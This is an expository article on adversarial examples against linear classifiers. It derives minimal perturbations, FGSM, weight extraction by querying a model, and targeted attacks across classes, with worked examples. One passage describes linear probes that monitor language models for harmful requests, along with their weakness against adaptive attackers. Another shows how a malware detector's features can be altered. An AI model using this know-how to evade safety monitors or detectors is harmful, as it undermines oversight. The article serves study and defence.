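# Adversarial Examples for Linear Classifiers: Targeted and Untargeted Attacks, and Why Linear Models Are Vulnerable

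## What are linear classifiers and adversarial examples?

A linear classifier sorts inputs into classes by adding up their measured properties, each multiplied by a fixed weight. An adversarial example is an input somebody has altered, usually by very little, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Linear classifiers are among the oldest and simplest models in machine learning. A short formula gives the smallest change that alters a linear classifier's output, whereas researchers generally have to search for that change in a deep neural network. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates the first attacks on linear spam filters to 2004, nine years before Szegedy and colleagues found the same failure in deep networks and coined the term "adversarial examples".

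### Features, weights and scores

The input to a classifier is a list of numbers, its features. For a photograph these can be the brightness values of the pixels; for an email, the number of times each word of some vocabulary occurs. Write x for the list and d for its length. A linear classifier with two classes holds a second list of the same length, the weight vector w, and one constant b. Its score is

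w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

The classifier predicts one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. A feature with a large positive weight counts strongly towards the first class, and a feature with a weight near zero has little effect on the score.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs whose score is exactly zero. With two features it is a straight line, with three a plane, and with more a hyperplane, which is the flat equivalent in higher dimensions. For example, if w = (2, −1) and b = −3, the input (3, 1) scores 2 and falls in the first class, while (1, 2) scores −3 and falls in the second. Moving from (3, 1) to (4, 3) leaves the score at 2 because the step is parallel to the boundary. A step of a given straight-line length changes the score most when it points along w, and the same step changes the score by the same amount wherever it starts.

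With more than two classes, each class has its own weight vector and constant, and the highest score wins. Stanford CS231n's *Image Classification* (2025), a lecture from a course on computer vision, works through a toy image of four pixels with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2:

| Class | Weights | Constant | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.2, −0.5, 0.1, 2.0 | 1.1 | −96.8 |
| Dog | 1.5, 1.3, 2.1, 0.0 | 3.2 | 437.9 |
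| Ship | 0, 0.25, 0.2, −0.3 | −1.2 | 60.75 |

The cat score is 0.2×56 − 0.5×231 + 0.1×24 + 2.0×2 + 1.1. (The lecture slide gives the ship score as 61.95 because it omits the constant.) The dog score is by far the highest. A realistic case differs only in size. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so it is a list of 3,072 numbers, and the classifier needs ten weight vectors of that length.

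The boundary between any two of the classes is also flat. The dog and ship scores are equal where (w_dog − w_ship)·x + (b_dog − b_ship) = 0, which is the boundary of a two-class linear classifier with weight vector w_dog − w_ship. Flat boundaries are the main limitation of these models. If one class forms a ring around the other, or if each class occupies two diagonally opposite quadrants, no weights will separate them.

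Several training methods produce a classifier of this form. Logistic regression, and softmax regression for more than two classes, choose the weights that make the correct labels of the training data most probable. The linear support vector machine (SVM) chooses weights that keep the boundary as far as possible from the training inputs on either side, with a penalty for inputs that are too close or on the wrong side. All of these methods produce weights and constants that classify a new input by its scores, so an attacker who has the weights does not need to know which method produced them.

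### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

*Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018), a set of MIT lecture notes, shows the usual illustration of an adversarial example, a photograph of a pig before and after the addition of a pattern too faint for the eye to notice. The classifier labels the altered photograph an airliner. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, a list of changes with one entry per feature, to the input x and submits x + δ instead.

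Without a limit on δ, the attacker could replace the pig with a picture of an airliner. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make. Comparing δ with ε requires a norm, which measures the size of a whole list of changes as a single number. Three norms are in common use. Suppose the attacker changes the four-pixel image above by δ = (3, −4, 0, 12), which turns it into (59, 227, 24, 14).

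- The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes: 3 + 4 + 0 + 12 = 19.
- The L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line length: √(9 + 16 + 0 + 144) = √169 = 13.
- The L-infinity norm is the largest single change: 12.

A change of 5 to all four pixels has an L1 norm of 20, an L2 norm of 10 and an L-infinity norm of 5. It is larger than the uneven change in the L1 norm but smaller in the other two. An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 6 could therefore make only the even change, while one with an L1 budget of 19 could make only the uneven one. A claim that a classifier withstands changes "of size ε" means little without the norm and the scale of the features. A change of 5 is faint if pixel values run from 0 to 255, but impossible if they have been rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

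For images, the usual norms are L-infinity, which caps the change to each pixel separately, and L2. L1 fits cases where the attacker's effort depends on the total amount of change, as when a spammer pads an email with extra words. All three only approximate the vaguer requirement that the altered input still be the same thing to a person or still do the same job. Mądry and colleagues count small rotations and shifts of a picture among the natural perturbations that these norms miss, since the picture looks the same but many pixel values can change a great deal. Conversely, in security, a change may be tiny in every norm and still be useless to the attacker because the altered program no longer runs.

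### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs a specific wrong class that the attacker chose in advance, such as "airliner" for the pig. With two classes, the two goals are the same because there is only one wrong class.

Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its weights. This is a strong assumption, but according to NIST, analysts make it mainly to learn how a system holds up against the worst possible adversary. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and can at most send it inputs and observe the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between. For example, the attacker may know how the features were extracted but not the trained weights.

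Some black-box systems return their scores or probabilities with each answer, while others return only the winning class. The difference is especially large for linear classifiers. If a two-class model returns raw scores and accepts any input, an input of all zeros reveals b, and an input with a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere reveals b plus the weight at that position. After d + 1 queries the attacker has every weight, which amounts to white-box access. For a classifier of CIFAR-10 images that means 3,073 queries, and since each query returns all ten scores, they reveal all ten weight vectors. If the system returns only the winning class, the attacker has to use repeated queries to locate the boundary. According to NIST, recent methods that do this typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, even though they were designed for far more complicated models. An attacker can also avoid most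 of the queries by training a substitute model, attacking that, and hoping that the same altered input fools the original, which researchers call transfer.

### Loss, gradient and neural network

A loss is a number that measures how badly a classifier does on an input whose correct class is known. In an example from Stanford CS231n, a classifier gives a picture of a cat a score of 3.2 for cat and scores of 5.1 and −1.7 for two other classes. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each score, which gives 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18, and divides each result by their sum, which gives 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the correct class's probability, here −ln 0.13 = 2.04. The loss would be zero if the classifier gave cat a probability of 1, and ln 10, about 2.3, if it gave ten classes equal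 scores. Training adjusts the weights to make the average loss over the training data small. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and looks for the perturbation within the budget that makes the loss on one input as large as possible.

The trainer and the attacker both use the gradient of the loss, which lists the loss's rate of change with respect to each number they can vary and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training by gradient descent computes the gradient with respect to the weights, takes a small step against it, and repeats this many times. The attacker computes the gradient with respect to the input features and steps along it. For a two-class linear classifier, the gradient of the score with respect to the input is w, whatever the input. For the cat picture, if the scores come from a linear classifier, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is very nearly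 0.87 times the weight vector of the class that scored 5.1 minus 0.87 times that of the cat. A step in that direction lowers the cat's score relative to its strongest rival.

A neural network is a chain of linear layers with a simple non-linear function between them. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights. The most common non-linear function is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Leaving out constants, a two-layer network computes the scores A₁·ReLU(A₂·x), where A₁ and A₂ are the tables of weights. Deep networks have many more layers. Without the ReLU, the two tables would multiply into one, and the network would be a linear classifier. With the ReLU, the network is piecewise linear. The input space divides into regions, and within each region the scores are weighted sums of the features, as in a linear classifier, but the weights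 differ between regions.

### Where linear classifiers are in use

In 2026, linear classifiers are most often used as the last layer of a neural network. The earlier layers turn the raw input into a list of features, and the linear layer turns the features into class scores. Researchers often train this last layer separately. *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026) describes training a single linear layer with the softmax loss while leaving the network underneath unchanged. The layer has one output for each of the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *DINOv3* (2025), which presents a large image network from Meta, reports 99.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a linear layer on top of the network's features, and an average of 93.0% over twelve collections of images. Meta released a trained linear classifier for ImageNet with the largest version,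 which has 7 billion parameters, and *CanViT* (2026) provides classifiers for five smaller versions that lacked them. An attacker who alters a photograph changes its pixels, which affect the linear layer only through the earlier layers, so the exact formula for the smallest change applies only to changes in the features.

Linear classifiers are also used to monitor language models. A linear probe is a linear classifier whose features are the internal numbers that a language model computes while it reads a prompt. To score a prompt for whether it requests help with a cyberattack, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, compute the weighted sum w·x at every word or word fragment and average the results. This takes little extra computation because the language model has already computed the features. Google has deployed probes of this general family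 in its Gemini models, though the design that Kramár and colleagues selected gives some parts of the prompt more influence than others, depending on their content, and is not purely linear. They also acknowledge that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the defence. Plain linear probes can also flag harmless prompts. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for harmful requests worked about as well on two successor models as on the model that had supplied their training data, but on an independent set of prompts they flagged between 29% and 42% of the harmless ones that sounded harmful.

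Linear classifiers have long been used to classify text, and still are. *Efficient Text Classification with Conformal In-Context Learning* (2025) starts from logistic regression on word counts that give rare words more weight, and cites an earlier study in which this classifier beat several neural language models of the BERT family. The classifier does worse when training examples are few or some classes are much rarer than others.

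The evidence that linear classifiers are used to detect malware mostly shows them being used in research. DREBIN, a 2014 detector of malicious Android apps, is a linear SVM on yes-or-no features, such as whether an app calls a given system function or has a given web address in its code. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia et al., 2025) still includes it as one of five representative detectors, the other four being more elaborate, and *DRMD* (2025) uses it as a baseline because it is so simple. An attacker can change these features much more directly than with a photograph. For example, adding an unused web address to an app switches one feature from 0 to 1 and changes the score by exactly that feature's weight.

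## How small a change flips a two-class linear classifier?

When an attacker adds a perturbation δ to an input x, the score becomes

w·(x + δ) + b = (w·x + b) + w·δ

Adding a perturbation δ to the input x changes the score w·x + b by w·δ. The decision flips when the score crosses zero, so the attacker must change the score by at least |w·x + b|, lowering it if it is positive and raising it if it is negative. The smallest δ that does this depends on the norm used to measure δ.

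### The best change in each norm

It is easier to start from the other end, with a fixed budget ε, and ask how far the attacker can move the score. Suppose the attacker wants to raise it. (To lower it, reverse every sign in δ.)

Under an L-infinity budget, each feature can change independently by up to ε. Changing feature i by δᵢ changes the score by wᵢδᵢ. The attacker can increase the score by at most ε|wᵢ| through this feature, by raising it by ε if its weight is positive and lowering it by ε if its weight is negative. Over all features, the maximum increase is ε times the L1 norm of w. Reaching it requires moving every feature with a non-zero weight by the full ε, even if the weight is tiny.

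Under an L1 budget of ε, the absolute changes to the features can add up to at most ε. Changing feature i by one unit moves the score by |wᵢ|, so the attacker moves the score most by spending the whole budget on the feature with the largest absolute weight. The score then moves by ε times that absolute weight, which is the L-infinity norm of w.

Under an L2 budget, w·δ equals the length of w times the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when δ points along w, so the best change is ε·w/‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the L2 norm of w. This moves each feature in proportion to its weight and moves the score by ε‖w‖₂.

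In all three cases, the largest movement is ε times a norm of the weight vector. Mathematicians call this the dual norm. L1 and L-infinity are dual to each other, and L2 is its own dual. A budget of ε is enough to reach the boundary if ε times the dual norm is at least |w·x + b|, so

smallest flipping change = |w·x + b| / (dual norm of w)

This is also the margin of x, its distance to the decision boundary. A change of exactly this size only produces a tie, so the attacker in Chan's (2020) Purdue University lecture *Min-Distance Attacks* moves to the boundary and then takes an extra step, which can be as small as the attacker likes.

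Take again the classifier with w = (2, −1) and b = −3, and the input (3, 1), whose score is 2.

| Norm of the change | Dual norm of w | Smallest flipping change | Input on the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 | (2.33, 1.67) |
| L2 | √(4 + 1) ≈ 2.24 | 2/2.24 ≈ 0.89 | (2.2, 1.4) |
| L1 | 2 | 2/2 = 1 | (2, 1) |

Each of the three boundary points is closest to the original input only in the norm used to find it. For example, the L2 solution changes the input by (−0.8, 0.4), which has an L-infinity norm of 0.8 and an L1 norm of 1.2, both larger than necessary to reach the boundary.

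The same pattern holds for the norms in between. For any p above 1, the Lp norm raises the absolute changes to the power p, sums them and takes the p-th root. Its dual is the Lq norm, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The best change moves each feature in proportion to its absolute weight raised to the power q − 1. For example, when p = 3, q is 1.5 and the features move in proportion to the square roots of their absolute weights.

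This geometry is older than the study of adversarial examples. Mangasarian's *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane* (1997) gave an explicit formula for the nearest point on a plane in any norm and used it to train classifiers by minimising the total distance of misclassified points to the plane. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) credits Melachrinoudis with a version from the same year and uses it to compute the best attack on a linear classifier.

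The formula also guarantees that if the budget ε is smaller than the margin, no perturbation within it can change the decision. The robust accuracy of a linear classifier is therefore the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly with a margin larger than ε. For deep networks, finding the smallest change is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves it efficiently in every case. According to Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, attacks on such networks sometimes drastically overestimate how large a change they need. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, derived a lower bound on the change needed to flip the decision of any classifier with smooth scores. For linear classifiers, the bound equals the smallest such change, and it extends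 to several classes by using the difference between two classes' weight vectors.

### A ten-feature example

Karpathy (2015), in *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet*, works through a logistic regression with ten features, weights of 1 or −1 and no constant.

| Input | Weight | Altered input |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 1.5 |
| −1 | −1 | −1.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 3.5 |
| −2 | −1 | −2.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
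| 2 | −1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| −4 | 1 | −3.5 |
| 5 | −1 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

The original input has a score of −3. Logistic regression converts a score s into a probability for class 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which here gives about 5%, so the classifier is 95% confident in class 0. The attacker moves each of the ten features by 0.5 in the direction of its weight. Each change adds 0.5 to the score, which raises it from −3 to 2 and the probability of class 1 to 88%.

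The direction of each change matters. If the attacker chose the direction of each 0.5 change by coin toss, only 11 of the 1,024 possible outcomes would put the score above zero.

Karpathy's attack goes further than it needs to. The L1 norm of the weights is 10, the L2 norm is √10 ≈ 3.16 and the L-infinity norm is 1. Dividing the distance of 3 that the score has to travel by each of these gives the smallest flipping changes:

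- 3/10 = 0.3 in L-infinity
- 3/3.16 ≈ 0.95 in L2
- 3/1 = 3 in L1

Since all the weights have the same absolute size, one perturbation is the smallest by all three measures. Moving each feature by 0.3 in the direction of its weight gives a largest change of 0.3, a straight-line length of 0.95 and a total change of 3. Many other perturbations are equally small in L1, such as raising the third feature from 3 to 6 and leaving the rest alone.

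The 95% confidence in class 0 is a poor guide to any of these distances, because scaling the weights changes the confidence without moving the boundary. For example, doubling all the weights changes the original input's score to −6 and lowers the probability of class 1 to 0.25%. But it also doubles the L1 norm of the weights, so the L∞ distance to the boundary is 6/20, which is still 0.3. Croce and Hein (2019) note more generally that multiplying all of a classifier's scores by a positive number doesn't change its decisions, and hence doesn't change its adversarial examples.

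### Why the fast gradient sign method is exact for logistic regression

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step attack for classifiers of any kind that have a gradient:

δ = ε · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x)

The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with 1, −1 or 0. The derivation assumes that the loss is linear near x, with the gradient as its weight vector. The best change under an L-infinity budget of ε is then ε times the sign of each gradient entry, as for any linear function. If the real loss curves, the gradient at x may poorly predict the loss a distance ε away. For this reason, Mądry and colleagues discourage using FGSM on deep networks.

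The loss of logistic regression does curve, but the attack is still exact. Write y = 1 for an input whose correct class is the positive one and y = −1 otherwise. The loss is

ln(1 + e^(−y(w·x + b)))

The gradient of the loss with respect to x is −y·w times the probability that the model gives to the wrong class. That probability is always positive, so the sign of the gradient is −y times the sign of w. FGSM therefore lowers the score by ε‖w‖₁ for a positive input and raises it by the same amount for a negative one, where ‖w‖₁ is the L1 norm of w. No other perturbation within the budget moves the score further. This perturbation also increases the loss the most, because the loss depends on x only through the score and always rises as the score moves towards the wrong class.

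The ten-feature example shows that the linear approximation can badly underestimate the loss after an attack and still identify the perturbation that increases it most. If class 0 is correct, the loss on the original input is 0.05. With ε = 0.5, extrapolating from the gradient predicts a loss of 0.29 after the attack, but the actual loss is 2.13. The attacker doesn't need an accurate estimate of the loss, because the same perturbation maximizes both the approximation and the true loss.

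Substituting the worst perturbation into the loss gives

ln(1 + e^(−y(w·x + b) + ε‖w‖₁))

*Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) starts from this expression, without the constant b, and obtains it from the same duality between L1 and L-infinity. Goodfellow and colleagues printed a version that also multiplies ε‖w‖₁ by y. That version is correct for the positive class but has the wrong sign for the negative class, where it would make the attack reduce the loss.

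*Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) derives the worst case for any norm by replacing the L1 norm of w with the relevant dual norm. It does the same for the hinge loss used in support vector machines, max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b)). The formula for the worst perturbation still holds for this loss, but FGSM can fail to find that perturbation. If an input is on the correct side with a score above 1 in absolute value, the hinge loss is zero for it and all the inputs near it, so the gradient is zero and FGSM leaves the input unchanged. Logistic regression has a milder version of this problem, because a very large score can make the gradient so small that the computer rounds it to zero. An attacker who knows the weights can avoid both failures by taking the signs directly from w.

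### Handwritten 3s and 7s

Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. They trained a logistic regression to tell 3s from 7s, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Its error rate was 1.6% on the original images and 99% after FGSM with ε = 0.25.

The attack here is exact, so the 99% error rate is the true worst case for the perturbations that the experiment allowed. For most other models, a better attack might raise the measured error rate. Nearly every image was within 0.25 of the boundary in the L-infinity norm. The sign of w does not depend on the input, so the attacker computes one pattern of +0.25 and −0.25, adds it to all the images of one digit and subtracts it from all the images of the other. The pattern looks like neither digit, and according to Goodfellow and colleagues, a person would not readily see that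 it has anything to do with the difference between 3s and 7s.

People can see the change, though. A shift of 0.25 is a quarter of the way from black to white, or about 64 of the 255 steps in an ordinary 8-bit image. Goodfellow and colleagues justify a shift this large by arguing that MNIST pixels essentially record "ink" or "no ink", so a classifier should still label the altered digits correctly, and that people read them without difficulty. This seems a fair reason to count the classifier's answers as mistakes. However, their theoretical argument starts from a much stricter standard, under which a classifier's output should not change when each pixel shifts by less than 1/255, which is too little for the image format to record. The experiment does not show that the 3-against-7 classifier fails this standard. The score moves in proportion to ε, so an attack at 1/255 moves each score only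 about one sixty-fourth as far as an attack at 0.25, and can flip only images that were already very close to the boundary.

### When pixels have to stay in range

The formula for the smallest change assumes that features can take any value. A pixel cannot be darker than black or brighter than white, so an attacker who must submit a valid image may be unable to make the change the formula gives. In that case, the formula gives only a lower bound, and the smallest valid change may be larger.

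For an L-infinity attack with a fixed budget, clipping keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. The attacker moves each pixel by ε in the direction that helps the attack, stopping at 0 or 1 if the pixel gets there first. This still gives the best valid attack, because changing one pixel doesn't reduce how much the others can change. Clipping works less well in L1 or L2, because a pixel that hits its limit leaves part of the budget unused, and the attacker should use it on other pixels. Hein and Andriushchenko showed how to find the exact smallest change for all three norms, with procedures that take little longer than sorting the features.

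Suppose a four-pixel image has the values (0.1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and the classifier has w = (4, −3, 2, −1) and b = 2.6. The score is 2. The attacker wants to darken the first pixel because it has the largest weight, but can lower it by only 0.1 before it reaches 0.

| Norm | Smallest change without limits | Smallest change with limits | Valid perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 0.20 | 0.27 | (−0.1, 0.27, −0.27, 0.27) |
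| L2 | 0.37 | 0.44 | (−0.1, 0.34, −0.23, 0.11) |
| L1 | 0.50 | 0.65 | (−0.1, 0.5, −0.05, 0) |

In the L2 case, the attacker moves the first pixel to its limit, which lowers the score by 0.4, and then moves the other three in proportion to their weights until the score has dropped by the remaining 1.6. Clipping the unrestricted L2 solution instead would lower the score only to 0.67, and the attack would fail. In the L1 case, the attacker moves the first pixel to its limit, raises the second to 1, and still has to darken the third slightly.

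Limits on feature values matter most for the L1 norm, because its unrestricted solution puts the whole change on one feature. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) uses an L1 budget of 12 for CIFAR-10 images, whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. The unrestricted formula would change a single value by 12, which is impossible. If the pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each can move by about 0.5 on average, and the best valid change alters more than 24 values. Standard L1 attacks had ignored this effect of the limits when choosing a direction, and the paper found that earlier work had therefore overestimated the L1 robustness of image classifiers.

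Limits on the pixels can also put the boundary out of reach. For a two-class linear classifier, this happens only if every valid image falls in the same class. Otherwise, a large enough budget will flip any input, since the attacker can replace it with a valid image from the other class. When the boundary is out of reach, the attacker's best option is to move every pixel with a non-zero weight to whichever end of its range helps, which Croce and Hein (2019) describe as moving to the corner of the box nearest the boundary.

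These limits weaken the attack considerably on MNIST digits. Most of their pixels are close to 0 or 1, so each can move in only one direction, and for many of them that is the wrong direction for the attacker. If the pixels that can only move the wrong way carry half of the total absolute weight, a given ε moves the score only half as far as the formula allows, and the attacker needs twice the ε to flip the same image.

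## What changes when the attacker wants a particular wrong class?

When a linear classifier has more than two classes, the inputs it assigns to each class form a region with flat sides. An untargeted attacker only has to move the input out of the correct class's region, through whichever side is nearest. A targeted attacker has to move it into the chosen class's region, and other regions may lie in between.

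### The cost of leaving the correct class

Write s_k for the score w_k·x + b_k of class k, and y for the correct class, which wins before the attack. The boundary between y and a rival k is that of a two-class classifier with weight vector w_y − w_k, so the two-class formula gives the distance to it. The untargeted cost is the smallest of these distances:

untargeted cost = smallest value, over all rivals k, of (s_y − s_k) / (dual norm of w_y − w_k)

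This is exact because a wrong answer requires some rival class k to score at least as high as y, so the attacker must move the input at least as far as the boundary between k and y. No attack can therefore be smaller than the smallest of these distances. The attacker can also get arbitrarily close to that minimum by moving to the closest point on the nearest boundary, where a rival ties with y. No third class can score higher than both there, because it would have tied with y at a smaller distance, making its boundary the nearest. A tiny further step then causes a wrong answer. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the formula for L2, extends it to other norms, and uses it as the basis of an attack on deep networks.

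The wrong class that can be reached with the smallest perturbation is not always the runner-up. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, describe the score gap as the distance the attacker has to cover and the norm of the weight difference as the speed. Suppose a classifier has one feature x and three classes, where A always scores 1, B scores x, and C scores −3x − 1.5. At x = 0 the scores are 1, 0 and −1.5. B is 1 behind A and gains at speed 1 as x rises, so it catches up at x = 1. C is 2.5 behind but gains at speed 3 as x falls, so it catches up at x = −0.83. An attacker who tried only the runner-up would overestimate the smallest perturbation needed by a fifth.

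If the classifier has no constant terms, all the boundaries pass through the origin. The attacker can then also find the class that requires the smallest perturbation by choosing the k for which w_y − w_k makes the largest angle with x. *Optimization Models and Interpretations for Three Types of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) uses this rule for linear support vector machines.

### The cost of reaching a chosen class

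A target class t has to beat every other class at once. For each rival k, the altered input x + δ must satisfy

(w_t − w_k)·(x + δ) + (b_t − b_k) ≥ 0

If t starts with a lower score than k, meeting the condition for k requires a perturbation at least as large as the distance to the boundary between t and k. The largest of these distances is therefore a lower bound on the size of a successful targeted perturbation. The attack can require a larger perturbation than this bound, because the smallest change that raises t's score above one class's score may leave another class with a higher score than t.

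Suppose a linear classifier has two features, three classes and no constant terms. The weight vectors are (1, 0) for class A, (0, 1) for class B and (−1, 0) for class C. The input (2, 1) gives scores of 2, 1 and −2, so the classifier predicts A.

| Boundary | Score gap | L2 norm of weight difference | Distance | Nearest point | Winner there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1.41 | 0.71 | (1.5, 1.5) | A and B tie |
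| A and C | 4 | 2 | 2.00 | (0, 1) | B |
| B and C | 3 | 1.41 | 2.12 | (0.5, −0.5) | A |

The shortest move that leaves A has length 0.71. An attacker who wants C can't stop at the nearest tie between A and C, where B scores higher than both, or at the nearest tie between B and C, where A still scores highest. C wins only where the first feature is negative and the two features add up to less than zero. The closest point on the boundary of that region is its corner at (0, 0), where all three classes tie. That corner is √5 ≈ 2.24 away, which is farther than either pairwise tie and over three times the distance needed to leave A.

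The shortfall depends on the norm. The same change, (−2, −1), has size 2 in L-infinity and 3 in L1. In both norms, the larger pairwise distance equals the exact minimum size, so there is no shortfall.

Averaging can improve the bound. If C scores higher than both A and B, it also scores higher than any weighted average of their scores. This average is itself a linear score, with an averaged weight vector, so the two-class formula gives the distance at which C can first match it. With a weight of 1/3 on A and 2/3 on B, the averaged weight vector is (1/3, 2/3) and the averaged score at (2, 1) is 4/3. C's score is 10/3 lower, and its weight vector differs from the average by (−4/3, −2/3), which has length 1.49. Dividing 10/3 by this length gives 2.24, the exact minimum distance. By the duality theory of convex optimisation, some weighted average of the other classes' scores gives the exact minimum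 distance whenever the target class is reachable and doesn't already have the highest score.

With many classes, the attacker uses a standard solver. In L2 the task is a quadratic programme: minimise the squared length of the change, subject to linear inequalities. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) notes that a classifier with k classes contributes k − 1 of these inequalities. In L1 and L-infinity the task becomes a linear programme. Limits on pixel values add further linear inequalities. To fool several linear classifiers with one change, the attacker may need to solve a separate programme for every combination of answers, up to 1,000 for three classifiers with ten classes each. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) applies the same kind of programme inside the linear regions of a neural network.

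With two classes there is only one inequality, and every input beyond the boundary belongs to the target, so targeted and untargeted attacks need the same size of perturbation. With more classes, an untargeted attack needs only the smallest of the perturbations that the targeted attacks need. In the example, reaching B takes a perturbation of size 0.71, the same as leaving A. DeepFool always moves the input toward the nearest boundary, so the attacker cannot choose the class, and *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) accordingly lists it as an untargeted attack only.

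Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, posed the targeted problem in this form, asking for the smallest L2 change that produces a chosen label while every pixel stays between 0 and 1. Their method minimises a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for the target class, and adjusts the weighting until the label changes. They stated that this would give the exact answer for a convex loss. Cross-entropy on a linear classifier is convex, and the statement holds with two classes but can fail with three. In the example, the method enters C's region at about (−0.14, 0.14), at a distance of 2.31 instead of the minimum of 2.24. The loss keeps falling as C's score rises further above A's, so the method uses part of the change to widen that gap more than the attacker needs.

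### Targets that no input can reach

Some classes never win, whatever the input. Suppose the example had a fourth class, D, with the weight vector (0, 0.5) and no constant. This vector is a quarter of A's plus half of B's plus a quarter of C's, so D's score is always the same weighted average of the other three scores. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so D can at best tie for the highest score.

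D's weight vector lies inside the triangle whose corners are the other three. With more classes or features, the triangle becomes the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the other weight vectors. Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020) prove in *Stolen Probability* that if a language model has no constants, a word whose weight vector lies inside the hull can never be the model's most probable word. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) call such classes unargmaxable in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*.

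A class of this kind can still win if its constant is large enough. If D has a constant of 1, it wins inside a triangle around the origin with corners at (0, −2), (2, 2) and (−2, 2). In general, a target is unreachable if some average of its rivals has the same weight vector and a constant at least as large. Demeter and colleagues leave out the constants because they were small in the model they examined, but their proof does not show that constants are small in general. Grivas and colleagues include them and test the classes in two stages. A fast approximate search shows that most classes are reachable by finding an input at which each beats all the others. For the few that remain, a slower linear programme either finds such an input or proves that none exists.

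Without constants, any region that exists extends to infinity, but with constants a region can be bounded, as D's triangle is. The range of the inputs then matters, because an attacker who must submit a valid image cannot reach a class whose whole region lies outside the permitted pixel values, even if the unrestricted formula gives a finite perturbation size.

Classes inside the hull are a concern mainly when there are more classes than features. With k classes and at least k − 1 features, every ranking of the classes is possible, barring coincidences among the weights. A CIFAR-10 classifier has ten classes and 3,072 features, so every class is reachable if pixel values are unlimited. A translation model, by contrast, may choose among 30,000 word fragments using about 1,000 features. Demeter and colleagues flagged between 2,009 and 6,155 words as inside the hull in small language models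 with 50 to 200 features. These counts are rough because the detection method was approximate and they set its threshold to flag at least 1,000 words.

Grivas and colleagues found no unreachable words in seven widely used language models, using a two-stage test that gives a definite answer for every word. In 13 of 143 translation models they did find unreachable words, nearly all of which were rare or garbled fragments. They also tried random weights with 10,000 classes, and expect no unreachable classes once there are more than about 30 features. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) used the same code to check two more language models and also found no unreachable words. So most target classes can be reached, and the attacker only has to worry about how large a change to the input that takes.

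### Which direction to push

An attacker can avoid solving an optimisation problem by choosing a direction and moving the input along it until the target class has the highest score. Three directions are common, and each is the target's weight vector minus another vector.

The simplest choice is to push the input along w_t, the target's weight vector, which raises the target's score fastest. Pushing along w_t − w_y, where w_y is the correct class's weight vector, closes the gap between those two classes' scores fastest. To lower the target's cross-entropy loss fastest, the attacker pushes along w_t minus the average of all the classes' weight vectors, weighted by their softmax probabilities. This points in the same direction as w_t minus a weighted average of the other classes' weight vectors.

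| Direction in the three-class example | L2 distance to reach B | L2 distance to reach C |
|---|---|---|
| Target's weights alone | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Difference from the correct class | 0.71 | 3.00 |
| Softmax gradient at the original input | 0.71 | 2.63 |
| Exact solution | 0.71 | 2.24 |

The difference of weights is the ideal direction for B, because A's is the only score that B's has to overtake. For C, it doesn't account for B, so the input passes through B's region between distances 1 and 3 before it is classified as C. Goodfellow and colleagues mention a similar problem with attacks that turn random noise into a chosen class, where a push towards one class may accidentally raise the score of another, and say this is more likely with more classes.

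The softmax gradient gives B too little weight. It subtracts an average with 73% of the weight on A and 27% on B, because A is far more probable at the original input, whereas the exact solution puts 33% on A and 67% on B. If the attacker recomputes the gradient after each small step, B's share grows as its probability rises. Under an L-infinity budget, only the signs of the direction's components matter. The softmax gradient's signs are (−1, −1), and a perturbation in that direction reaches C at size 2, the exact minimum, while the other two directions need 3.

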